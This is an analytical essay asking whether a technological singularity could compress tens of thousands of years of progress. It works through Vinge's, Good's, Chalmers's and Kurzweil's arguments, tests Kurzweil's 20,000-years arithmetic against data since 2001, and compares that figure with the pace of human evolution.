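# Could a technological singularity compress tens of thousands of years of human progress into a short time?

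## What the singularity is and what it is said to do for human capability

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machines of greater than human intelligence drive change too fast for earlier experience to guide us. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) compared the change ahead to the rise of human life on Earth. He wrote that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably arrive within the next century. The quotation marks are Vinge's, and he did not calculate the figure, so it is best read as "unimaginably far off". Taken literally, a million years of progress in a century would be an average speed-up of 10,000 times. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later gave a more definite figure of 20,000 years of progress for the twenty-first century.

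Vinge argued that once something more intelligent than a person does the research, research will speed up and produce still more intelligent entities, each sooner than the last. He compared the size of this step to the advantage that human foresight has over natural selection. He said he would be surprised if greater than human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He could describe the weeks after its appearance only by analogy, again to the rise of humankind.

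The word "singularity" was used in this sense before Vinge. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, which Vinge did not consider enough for a singularity. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

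Later writers have used the term in several senses, which the philosopher David Chalmers sorts by strictness in *The Singularity* (2010). In the loose sense, it means any ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In what he calls the core sense, it means an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. In the strict mathematical sense, speed and intelligence become infinite in a finite time. People now also apply the term to the present. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the world in October as being in the early stages of the singularity in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026). He pointed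 to AI systems that had begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes on their own. That evidence fits the loose sense and does not commit Clark to any particular number of years of progress.

### Good's argument

The core sense of "singularity" goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined it as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a successor that people could not. That successor would be an even better designer, and the process would repeat. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need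 to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge quotes this condition, but some retellings omit it. Good thought it more probable than not that this would all happen within the twentieth century.

In his timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) finds the mechanism in a 1959 paper by Good. He finds a vaguer version in Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers".

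Good does not fully explain why a machine that designs machines better than people do could build one better than itself. Chalmers points out that people built the first such machine. If it can build something better than people can, it can therefore build something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later generation, provided that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers calls this condition the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

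The thesis could fail if the gains shrink with each generation. In Chalmers's example, a 10% increase in intelligence yields a 5% increase in the next generation, which yields 2.5% in the one after that. Intelligence keeps rising but never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. Intelligence might also be a poor guide to design ability. Chalmers replies that the thesis does not have to hold for every possible system or forever. Perhaps a hundred sizeable steps within one class of systems would be enough to reach superintelligence, which he defines as a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

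Good's argument also leaves the timescale open. Chalmers allows decades to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls that conservative and thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. He adds the proviso "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of will to build such systems, and deliberate prevention.

### Four routes, two of which change people

Good wrote about machines. Vinge listed four ways in which greater than human intelligence might come about:

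- computers become superhumanly intelligent themselves;
- large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between computers and people become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological science improves the natural human intellect.

Interfaces and biology bear most directly on human capability because they are the routes that change people. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely an easier route than AI alone, because the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings.

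The engineering Vinge described was modest, however. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly reworded version of the essay, Vinge (1993) notes that a direct link to the brain carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. A connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and the precise placement of an enormous web of electrodes. Adding a high-bandwidth channel to those the brain already has would be harder still. Vinge suggested having the connection in place while the brain develops in the embryo, and trying this on animals first. Such an interface would help only people born after its invention, which is hard to reconcile with a leap that takes a decade.

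Chalmers considers a wider range of enhancements, including genetic, pharmacological, surgical and even educational ones, as well as implants. But he suspects that any enhancement that keeps a biological core will be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because biological tissue limits processing speed and the brain's architecture may limit what it can think. If he is right, machines will overtake people enhanced in these ways.

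### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that simply runs faster. He gave the example of a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. In one week of outside time, the prisoner could do about 19,000 years of thinking. Weak superhumanity would therefore be enough to produce tens of thousands of years of thinking in a very short time, although Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

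Strong superhumanity is a difference in quality. Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. The expected answer is no, though in the symposium version he added that a dog's mind might be another matter if it were cleverly rewired first. The example is a good reason not to treat years of thought as interchangeable, but it does not show that speed would add little to a human mind. People have built up science over thousands of years with much the same brains throughout, while dogs have built up none.

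Speed can also feed on itself, and this is where the mathematical sense of "singularity" comes in. Chalmers calls it a speed explosion and traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Assume that two years of design work double the speed of computers, and that AI systems running on those computers do the design work. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total is

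2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Within four years there would be infinitely many doublings. The laws of physics rule that out, as Chalmers says, but they do not obviously rule out speeds far beyond those of the human brain. He argues that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each, in principle, happen without the other. If each new machine were both twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, the two explosions would reinforce each other.

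### Whose capability?

"Human capability" can mean what an unaided person can do, what a person with tools can do, or what humanity as a whole can do. A large gain in one may leave another unchanged.

In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart distinguished processes that a person carries out alone, those that an artefact carries out alone, and those that the two carry out together. He considered someone from a society without cars or libraries who has all of our basic sensory, mental and motor abilities, but cannot drive through traffic or request a book because they lack the language, artefacts, methods and training that a modern society has accumulated. Humanity as a whole can therefore advance enormously while individuals' unaided abilities stay the same.

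A tool can improve people's performance while they use it and worsen their performance without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave fraction problems to several hundred American adults and randomly assigned about half of them an AI assistant that already had the solutions. People with the assistant solved more problems than the control group. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Those who had used it solved 71% of them, against 77% in the control group. An earlier run found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but its exclusion rules had probably removed more of the weaker participants from the control group. The effect is small and was measured after a session of about 15 minutes, so it is weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

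How people use the tool also seems to matter. The drop was concentrated among those who said they mainly asked for answers. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in the board games Connect Four and Othello in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. Players who reasoned aloud to the assistant tended to do better afterwards without it, and players who asked for the next move tended to do worse. These are correlations, and the players who reasoned aloud may have differed in other ways.

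Gains for individuals do not simply add up to a gain for humanity. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, and received 4.84 times more citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, measured by how far apart papers lie on a computed map of subjects. Most of the data concern older machine-learning methods, and a narrower range does not necessarily mean less knowledge. Still, the narrowing is a reason not to assume that scientific progress triples when a scientist's output does.

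Improvements to the unaided mind might also remain limited to a few people. Vinge feared that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

Philosophers disagree about whether a tool can be part of a person's mind. *Cognitive Artifacts* (Giardino, 2025) explains that Andy Clark and Chalmers count some tools as extensions of the mind, while Edwin Hutchins holds that a shopping list leaves memory unchanged and works by drawing on other skills. For Clark and Chalmers, better tools can amount to a better mind. On either view, we can still measure what people can do once the tool is gone.

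A leap in machine capability alone is not a leap in any of the three senses. Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The rise of humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees was an evolutionary-scale leap, but it did not improve the abilities of chimpanzees. In Vinge's comparison, people who remain as they are now would be in the chimpanzees' position. The best outcome he could imagine was that "humans themselves would become their own successors". Chalmers makes the more general point that an explosion in one capacity, such as programming, spreads to another only if the two are correlated. He suggests that it is more likely to spread to scientific ability than to happiness.

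### The premises

For the singularity to pack tens of thousands of years of human progress into a short time, four things have to be true.

1. Change accelerates far beyond its present rate, either because the acceleration seen in the past continues or because AI research speeds itself up as Good described.
2. The acceleration lasts long enough for thousands of years of progress to accumulate before diminishing returns, physical limits or a shortage of some input bring it to an end.
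3. Faster thinking yields faster technology. Experiments, construction and adoption must keep pace with ideas, or they become a bottleneck, a step that speeds up less than the others and so limits the whole.
4. The new technology changes people, within the same short time.

The alternatives in the first premise rest on different evidence. Continued acceleration is an extrapolation from history, whereas Good's mechanism could start even if the historical trend had flattened. The first two premises together imply only very capable machines. If the third also holds, people with access to the new tools gain a leap in capability, as does humanity as a whole if the gains spread and people keep control of the machines. What an unaided person can do changes only if the fourth premise holds as well.

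## The arithmetic behind "20,000 years of progress"

In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil puts a number on the first premise, accelerating change. He predicts that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress, where one year of progress is the amount of change that a calendar year brought at the 2001 rate. The total follows from his single rule that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years or, as he also puts it, that paradigm shifts take half as long each decade. By a paradigm shift he means a change in the basic approach to a problem, such as the move from vacuum tubes to transistors.

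### Adding up a century

Set the rate of progress in 2001 at 1. After ten years it is 2, after twenty years 4, and after a century 1,024. In general, the rate after *t* years is 2^(t/10). If it rises smoothly, the total for the century is the area under that curve:

(10 ÷ ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years of progress,

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. A rougher method treats the rate as constant within each decade. With the rate at the start of each decade, the sum is 10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512), or about 10,200. With the rate at the end of each decade, it is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or about 20,500.

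In the same essay, Kurzweil also says that a century of progress will take only 25 calendar years, and that the whole twentieth century amounted to about 25 years of progress. The table compares his figures with those the rule gives.

| Method | Twenty-first century | First 25 years | Twentieth century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-decade rates | 10,200 | 50 | 10 |
| Smooth rise | 14,800 | 67 | 14 |
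| End-of-decade rates | 20,500 | 100 | 20 |
| Kurzweil's figures | 20,000 | 100 | 25 |

The match in the first two columns suggests that Kurzweil used end-of-decade rates. That method overcounts because it applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. On the smooth curve, a century of progress takes about 30 years. His figure for the twentieth century matches none of the methods, but he lowered it to about 20 years in The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), which matches the end-of-decade sum.

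The 2006 article also forecast another 20 years of progress by 2014, and 20 more in the seven years after that. Those steps are close to the smooth curve, on which the first takes about twelve and a half years and the second six and a half. But they do not fit the earlier claim, because with only 40 years of progress complete by 2021, the remaining 60 would have to arrive in four or five years.

These discrepancies change the total by a factor of two at most, and the doubling time matters far more. In the mailing-list post *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Jim Fehlinger (2000) fitted a smooth curve to Kurzweil's claim and got 19,420 years of progress by 2100. His curve doubles every 9.6 years, so rounding that to "every decade" is enough to account for the gap. If the rate doubled every 20 years instead, the century would bring only about 900 years of progress.

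Most of the progress also comes late in the century. Under the smooth ten-year rule, the first half of the century brings about 450 years of progress, and the last decade brings about 7,400, half of the total. Most of the 20,000 years therefore depends on the doubling continuing without a break into the 2090s.

### The quickening that Kurzweil adds

Kurzweil's full model differs from the simple rule in that the doubling itself speeds up. His evidence comes from a comparison of 49 computing machines, in which he found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

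Kurzweil's explanation has two steps. He first assumes that the power of computers is proportional to accumulated knowledge of how to build them, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power available, so both grow exponentially. He then adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially. Knowledge therefore accumulates faster than under the first step alone, and the exponential growth rate itself rises over time, which he calls double exponential growth.

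A quickening of this kind could account for Kurzweil's larger companion figures. If doublings took longer in the past, the twentieth century would add up to more than 14 years of progress, and if they take less time in future, a century of progress could fit into 25 years. But the quickening would also vastly increase the long-run total. Suppose the growth rate itself grows exponentially, starting from one doubling per decade, and just fast enough to deliver 100 years of progress in the first 25. The twenty-first century would then bring roughly 10^17 years of progress. Kurzweil's 20,000 therefore comes from the simple rule, and a quickening strong enough to explain the 25-year figure would make the 20,000 far too small.

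Retellings have also changed the claim. In the Long Now Foundation's summary of Kurzweil's 2005 talk *Kurzweil's Law*, the next 100 years will bring changes equal to those of the last 20,000 years. That is a much weaker claim, because progress was slow for most of the last 20,000 years. On the simple rule, everything before 2001 adds up to only about 14 years of progress at the 2001 rate, and the world would have made that much progress again by 2011.

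### Thinking time

A similar number comes from an argument that does not use historical trends. Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than the captors, and so gets through about 19,000 years of thought in a week. The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris rounded the figure to 20,000 in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse*, a 2015 essay for the website Edge, and used it again in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016), a TED talk with more than six million views on TED's site.

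Harris asks his audience to imagine an AI no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so he concludes the machine should think roughly a million times faster than the people who built it. In a week, it would do 20,000 years of "human-level intellectual work".

The millionfold figure compares the speed of circuits and neurons. Thinking may not speed up by the same factor, because a machine may need many more steps than a brain, or fewer, to reach the same conclusion. Kurzweil estimates that circuits are ten million times faster than neurons, which by Harris's reasoning would give about 190,000 years of progress in a week.

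Even if the speed is right, the result measures how long a mind has been thinking, not how much it has found out. It might solve some problems in the first subjective month and remain stuck on others for all 20,000 years because the answer depends on an experiment that nobody has run. The figure also covers only one team's work. For a team of ten, 20,000 years comes to 200,000 person-years, which the world's several million researchers put in every week or two. The team has an advantage over those researchers because it can build on its own results for 20,000 years, while they work in parallel for a week or two, but its work still doesn't equal 20,000 years of research by all of humanity.

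Harris later treats thinking time as a competitive lead, saying that being six months ahead of rivals means being 500,000 years ahead "at a minimum". He again multiplies by a million, but the result is a minimum only if thinking is all that limits a developer's progress.

Kurzweil also equates thinking time with progress when he imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, for whom "an hour would result in a century of progress". A million hours is 114 years, so the speed alone accounts for the century, and the millionfold gain in intelligence adds nothing to the number. Speed alone also accounts for the result in his milder example, in which a thousand scientists become a thousand times smarter and a thousand times faster, and one year becomes a millennium.

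The two arguments also ask for very different speed-ups, the years of progress gained per calendar year.

| 20,000 years of progress in | Average speed-up | Time for one year of progress |
|---|---|---|
| A century | 200 | 1.8 days |
| A decade | 2,000 | 4.4 hours |
| A year | 20,000 | 26 minutes |
| A week | About 1,000,000 | 30 seconds |

Under Kurzweil's simple rule, the rate of progress doubles every ten years, which gives a speed-up of only 1,024 times by 2101. At that pace, 20,000 years of progress would first fit into a single decade between about 2105 and 2115, and into a single year in the 2140s. For such a decade to come sooner, something would have to accelerate progress beyond a doubling every ten years.

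### What counts as a year of progress

Progress, unlike thinking time, has no clear unit. Kurzweil measures it in paradigm shifts, but what counts as a paradigm shift is largely a matter of judgment. His historical chart has the same problem.

Even for a measurable quantity, the amount of progress depends on the unit chosen. Suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every year for 25 years. If a year of progress means one doubling, the period contains 25 years of progress, with no acceleration. If it means the absolute amount of computing power added in the first year, the period contains more than 33 million years of progress. A doubling is the better unit if each one opens up about as many new uses as the last, while the absolute amount is better if every extra calculation is worth as much as the ones before it. Kurzweil's rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade matches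 neither count.

*How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, objects to the rule itself. A doubling every decade is growth of about 7% a year, and each doubling adds as much as everything before it. The years from 1992 to 2002 would then contain as much progress as all the years from 1,000,000 BC to 1992. The post calls this impossible on any reasonable definition of human progress, which it takes to mean gains in knowledge, understanding or well-being.

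For some quantities, the result is ordinary. Computing power per dollar did gain more in absolute terms in that decade than in all earlier history. Kurzweil could also reply that doublings took longer in the past, so the rule should not be extended back to the Stone Age. But his own figures have a similar consequence. If the twentieth century's progress equaled 20 to 25 years at the rate of 2000, about a third of it came in the 1990s. That decade brought the web and the spread of mobile phones, while the other nine brought antibiotics, passenger aviation, the electrification of most homes and the computer. If asked to weigh these by their effect on human life, few people would give the 1990s a third of the total.

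Fehlinger noticed a different problem. The 20,000 depends only on the doubling time and the length of the period, so the same rule gives the twentieth century 20,000 years of progress at the 1900 rate. It also gives the years from 1960 to 2000 about 237 years of progress at the 1960 rate. Fehlinger's example is a novel Robert Heinlein wrote in 1956, in which household robots were in use by about 1970. The robots had still not arrived by 2000, after about 350 years of progress at the 1956 rate by the same rule. So a large number of years of progress need not bring what people expect.

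The pace of progress also differs by sector. Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) reports that technical progress in communications ran at 4% or 5% a year for decades, then jumped to 70% around 1990, at least for anything people could send digitally. Outside the sectors that computers affected, productivity growth had been slowing for decades. Exponential progress in one technology is compatible with either of the two outcomes the post describes. If the slow sectors set the pace, the economy approaches a standstill. If a growing share of the economy moves at the speed of computing, a few years of growth at 70% would make most economic calculations irrelevant.

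### Testing the rule from 2001 to 2026

By the smooth version of Kurzweil's rule, the 25 years since his essay should have produced about 67 years of progress at the 2001 rate, and progress in 2026 should be nearly six times as fast as it was in 2001. This can be tested by taking a measure of progress, finding its pace around 2001, and calculating how many years at that pace would have produced the change since then. The results below are approximate and scaled to 25 years, since most of the series end in 2024 or 2025.

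| Measure | Pace around 2001 | Pace since | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output per hour worked | 2.4% a year | About 1.9% a year | 20 |
| World life expectancy | Over 100 days a year | About 100 days a year | 25 |
| US life expectancy | Over 100 days a year | About 30 days a year | 8 |
| US maize yield per acre | About 2 bushels a year | About 2 bushels a year | 25 |
| Computing per dollar, counted in doublings | One a year | One every 2.5 years | 10 |
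| Computing per dollar, counted in absolute gains | Doubling in a year | About 1,000-fold in all | 1,000 |

Output per hour is the broadest of these measures, and Kurzweil used it. He noted that US labour productivity had grown by 1.6% a year until 1994 and by 2.4% a year after that, and wrote that growth was entering its explosive phase. Sixty-seven years of progress at 2.4% would have multiplied output per hour by five, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series shows a rise of somewhat more than half.

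In *Kurzweilomics*, the economist Arnold Kling (2005) used the rule to forecast productivity. He reasoned that if the rate of innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should double too, from 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005 to 7% in the next decade and 14% in the decade to 2025. Output per person would then rise more than sevenfold in 20 years, and an average income of $35,000 would become more than $250,000 after adjusting for inflation. Measured productivity rose by roughly 40% over those 20 years. Kling made the step from innovation to productivity himself, but Kurzweil had made a very similar claim that the economy's underlying growth rate would continue to double about every decade.

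Kurzweil's defence is that the statistics miss improvements in quality. A $1,000 computer counts as $1,000 of output even if it does far more than its predecessor. He cites an estimate by the economists Pete Klenow and Mark Bils that existing goods gain about 1.5% a year in value through better quality, while official inflation figures captured only 0.5% a year. The omission is real but too small to account for a fivefold rise in 25 years, which needs growth of about 6.6% a year. The statistics would have to understate growth by more than four percentage points every year. The error would also have to be larger now than in 2001, because correcting a constant error would raise the starting pace as well.

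The amount of progress measured by life expectancy depends heavily on the baseline rate. In the essay, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, but in an interview with Edge he put the gain at over 100 days. The table uses the lower figure, which matches the world average in the United Nations' estimates. At the higher rate, the world's gain over 25 years amounts to only about 14 years of progress. The United States gained much less than the world, going from about 77 years in 2001 to about 79 in 2024, with a sharp fall during the COVID-19 pandemic. Neither series shows the gains growing from year to year.

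We can apply this test to maize yields, which have risen steadily. American farmers harvested about 138 bushels an acre in 2001 and 179 in 2024, according to the Department of Agriculture. Yields have grown by about two bushels an acre each year since the 1950s, which is constant progress in absolute terms but a gradual slowdown in percentage terms.

Computing is the only measure in the table that can exceed 67, and only when one counts absolute gains. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Kurzweil said that computing was exactly where it should be on the curve he had begun projecting 36 years earlier, in 1981. But the research institute Epoch AI found that the calculations per second that a dollar buys on graphics processors doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported for 2001. Chips built for the low-precision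 arithmetic of neural networks have gained more. Still, the formula in his essay has computing power per dollar rising about 25-million-fold between 2001 and 2026, while at Epoch's pace it would rise about a thousandfold.

The evidence of acceleration is stronger for DNA sequencing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that sequencing a human-sized genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The cost halved about every 1.6 years until 2007, then fell much faster for several years. At the early pace, the full drop would have taken about 28 years, so those 21 years brought about 28 years of progress, compared with the 46 given by the rule.

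A discovery that an AI system makes in 2026 will take years to affect harvests or lifespans, so most of these series would not yet show a recent acceleration. They do show that the broad measures of human life did not speed up on Kurzweil's schedule over the first quarter of the century, and because doubling compounds, a late start greatly reduces the total. If the rate of progress stayed constant until 2026 and then began to double every decade, the hundred years from 2001 would bring about 2,600 years of progress instead of 14,800. To reach 20,000 by 2101 after such a start, the rate would have to double about every seven years, which is faster than the trend Kurzweil used to derive the figure.

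## How much evolution changed human beings, and how long it took

Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of human life on Earth, while Kurzweil and Harris spoke of 20,000 years of progress. Researchers can use fossils and DNA to date the main steps of human evolution and estimate how large each one was, so we can compare these two amounts of change.

### From the chimpanzee split to *Homo sapiens*

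The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six million years ago. The genome comparison in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* lists estimates from 5 million to 10.6 million years, and the oldest estimate relies on mutation rates from other apes. At 25 to 29 years per generation, six million years is between 200,000 and 240,000 generations.

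The most visible change since then is in brain size. The earliest members of the human lineage had brains of about 350 ml, somewhat smaller than those of today's great apes, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. By the late Old Stone Age, the average for *Homo sapiens* had reached 1,499 ml, about four times as much. It has fallen a little since. Spread evenly over seven million years, the growth comes to about 3 ml every 20,000 years, or a quarter of one percent of a modern brain.

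This growth was uneven, however. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, sorted skulls from the past 3.2 million years by age. Brain size changed little until 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stalled until 700,000 years ago, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. It was roughly static for more than 60% of the period. Yet Gingerich estimates that it typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, about the same as biologists measure in the field today. Seven such steps in the same direction would add a full standard deviation. Traits can change quickly, but this growth took millions of years because most of the steps cancelled each other out.

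Researchers disagree about the pattern of brain growth. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the growth took place within species and that it accelerated in later lineages. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* objects that growth within species should have been smooth and gradual, which is hard to reconcile with the long pauses. Brain size is also an imperfect guide to ability. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* points out that *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml.

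The oldest fossils that most palaeoanthropologists assign to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. The Harvard geneticist David Reich said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the lineages leading to living people began to diverge between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago.

### Genetic change in the last 50,000 years

Between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, people began to make representational art and bead necklaces, and their tools changed more quickly. Geneticists have found no sign that a single mutation, such as one that made complex language possible, caused these changes. A mutation that swept through the whole species would have left a stretch of DNA that nearly everyone alive inherited from one recent ancestor. In 2016, Reich and his colleagues looked for such a stretch and found none from the last 400,000 years. Many small genetic changes could still have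 added up to a shift in ability.

For a long time, similar evidence suggested that human biology had barely changed since then. Nautilus' *What Both the Left and Right Get Wrong About Race* cites the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that people built all of civilisation with bodies and brains that had stayed the same for at least 40,000 years. Europeans and East Asians descend from a common population that lived about that long ago. Strong selection could easily have made some genetic variants universal in one group and absent in the other, but almost no such variants exist.

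The anthropologist John Hawks and his colleagues came to a different view in 2007, as he describes in *How human evolution has been speeding up*. They found hundreds of variants that had arisen within the last 40,000 years and spread faster than chance would allow, which implied a rate of change about ten times the long-term one. If selection had been that strong for 100,000 years, hundreds of mutations would have spread to everyone by now, so they concluded that it must have sped up recently. Hawks gives two reasons: farming and migration exposed people to new diets, diseases and climates, and a population a hundred times larger produced more useful mutations. Reich puts less weight on population size. He argues that once there are about a million people, every possible mutation appears within a few generations, so time is the limit on strong selection.

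Ancient DNA has since let researchers track how variants spread. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), a study from Reich's laboratory, used DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. For each of 9.7 million variants, the team tested whether when people lived helped predict how common the variant was, after accounting for how closely everyone in the sample was related. They identified 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted in the last 10,000 years, and estimated that there were at least 3,800 in all.

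Many of the clearest cases of selection concern disease. One variant that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis spread from almost no gene copies to about 9% of them, then fell to about 3% in the last 3,000 years, plausibly because tuberculosis had become common. Variants for lighter skin also spread, and variants that increase body fat became rarer. But directional selection accounts for only about 2% of the change in how common variants are, and migration and chance account for most of the rest.

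The number of cases of natural selection researchers find depends heavily on their sample and method. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) analysed 7,244 people from ancient and present-day populations in five world regions and found 31 clear signals of selection. But the larger count fits what Hawks inferred from living people, and both studies found that human biology kept changing.

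### What the DNA shows about cognition

The most disputed result in Akbari and colleagues' paper concerns polygenic scores, which add up a person's genetic variants, weighting each by its statistical association with a trait in people today. Over 10,000 years, the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Nearly all of the rise happened more than about 2,000 years ago. The team found no trend in the score for brain volume.

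Mixing between populations can produce a false trend. The data appeared to show overwhelming evidence of selection on height until the team corrected for this mixing, and then the evidence disappeared. To check the schooling result, the team used associations between genetic variants and schooling that other researchers had measured in East Asia. The variants linked to more schooling there had also become more common in ancient Europe and the Near East. The history of European migrations could not have produced that match, so it is strong evidence that selection favoured these variants. It is much less clear how the variants helped the people who carried them.

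A rise in the score is not an equal rise in intelligence. In the interview, the host Dwarkesh Patel translated a shift of one standard deviation into the median person moving to the 85th percentile, but that is a percentile of the score. Scores of this kind account for about a tenth of the variation in test results among living people. At that accuracy, a shift of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a rise of about 0.23 in test results, or three to four IQ points. The true genetic effect could be larger, since other variants that the score misses may have shifted too. It could also be smaller, for several reasons:

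- Variants that mattered in the past may since have disappeared or become too rare to detect. Carlson, Rice and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic score accuracy in ancient samples*, show mathematically that this alone makes scores considerably less accurate for ancient people.
- The effect of a variant depends on how people live. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that culture can hide a genetic effect, reveal it or even reverse it.
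- Selection may have been compensating for something else. If a worse diet lowered people's performance, for example, selection could favour variants that raised it again, and the score would rise while ability stayed the same.

Selection may also have been acting on another trait. Reich points out that the schooling score is closely related to body weight, walking pace and the age at which women have their first child. In Iceland, the score fell by about 0.1 standard deviations within a century, and the association with schooling disappears when researchers control for the age of first-time mothers. Reich speculates that the score reflects a tendency to put things off, or to have fewer children and invest more in each.

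A second analysis suggests that not every mental ability changed in the same way. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* examined 3,244 ancient West Eurasians from roughly the last 19,000 years. The score for general cognition rose, but a group of variants related to language ability remained about equally common throughout.

The result has also become part of a political argument. According to *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026), an essay on Anthropology.net, the writer Emil Kirkegaard took the preprint as evidence that hunter-gatherers were "apparently much duller than the farmers". According to the essay, studies within families and tests of how well genetic scores work in other populations undercut genetic explanations of average differences between racial groups. Akbari and colleagues add that schooling and test scores mean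 little for societies without writing.

Even if tested intelligence itself had risen by 0.74 standard deviations, the gain would be modest, at 11 IQ points in 10,000 years. Average scores in many countries rose by about three points per decade for much of the twentieth century, a similar gain in about 40 years. Genetic change is far too slow to explain that rise, so the cause must have been better schooling, health and nutrition, or greater familiarity with tests.

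### Two different claims

Twenty thousand years ago, roughly 700 to 800 generations back, everyone lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. Since then, people have developed farming, cities, writing, science and industry, while their biology has changed mainly in how they resist disease, digest food and cope with sunlight. Tens of thousands of years of human progress therefore means mainly cultural change. The evolution of modern humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees was a different kind of change, and took about 300 times as long as those 20,000 years.

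| | 20,000 years of human history | An evolutionary-scale leap |
|---|---|---|
| Time it took | 20,000 years | About 6 million years |
| Generations | 700 to 800 | 200,000 to 240,000 |
| Change in the brain | A slight reduction in size | About four times larger |
| Change in way of life | From foraging to industry | From ape to human forager |
| Compression needed to fit it into a decade | 2,000-fold | 600,000-fold |

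Kurzweil's 20,000 years are a third quantity, because he counts them at the 2001 pace of change, which was much faster than the pace in most of history.

The longer period differs from the shorter one in kind as well as length. A distant observer of the Earth would have seen little evidence of the evolutionary leap until farming began, and most of the visible change has come in the last few centuries. Neither claim implies the other, since technology can advance enormously while people's unaided abilities stay the same.

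### The argument from human evolution

Some writers use human evolution as evidence that a singularity is likely. A modest biological change, over a short time by evolutionary standards, gave humans control of the planet, so a modest gain in machine intelligence might have consequences just as large.

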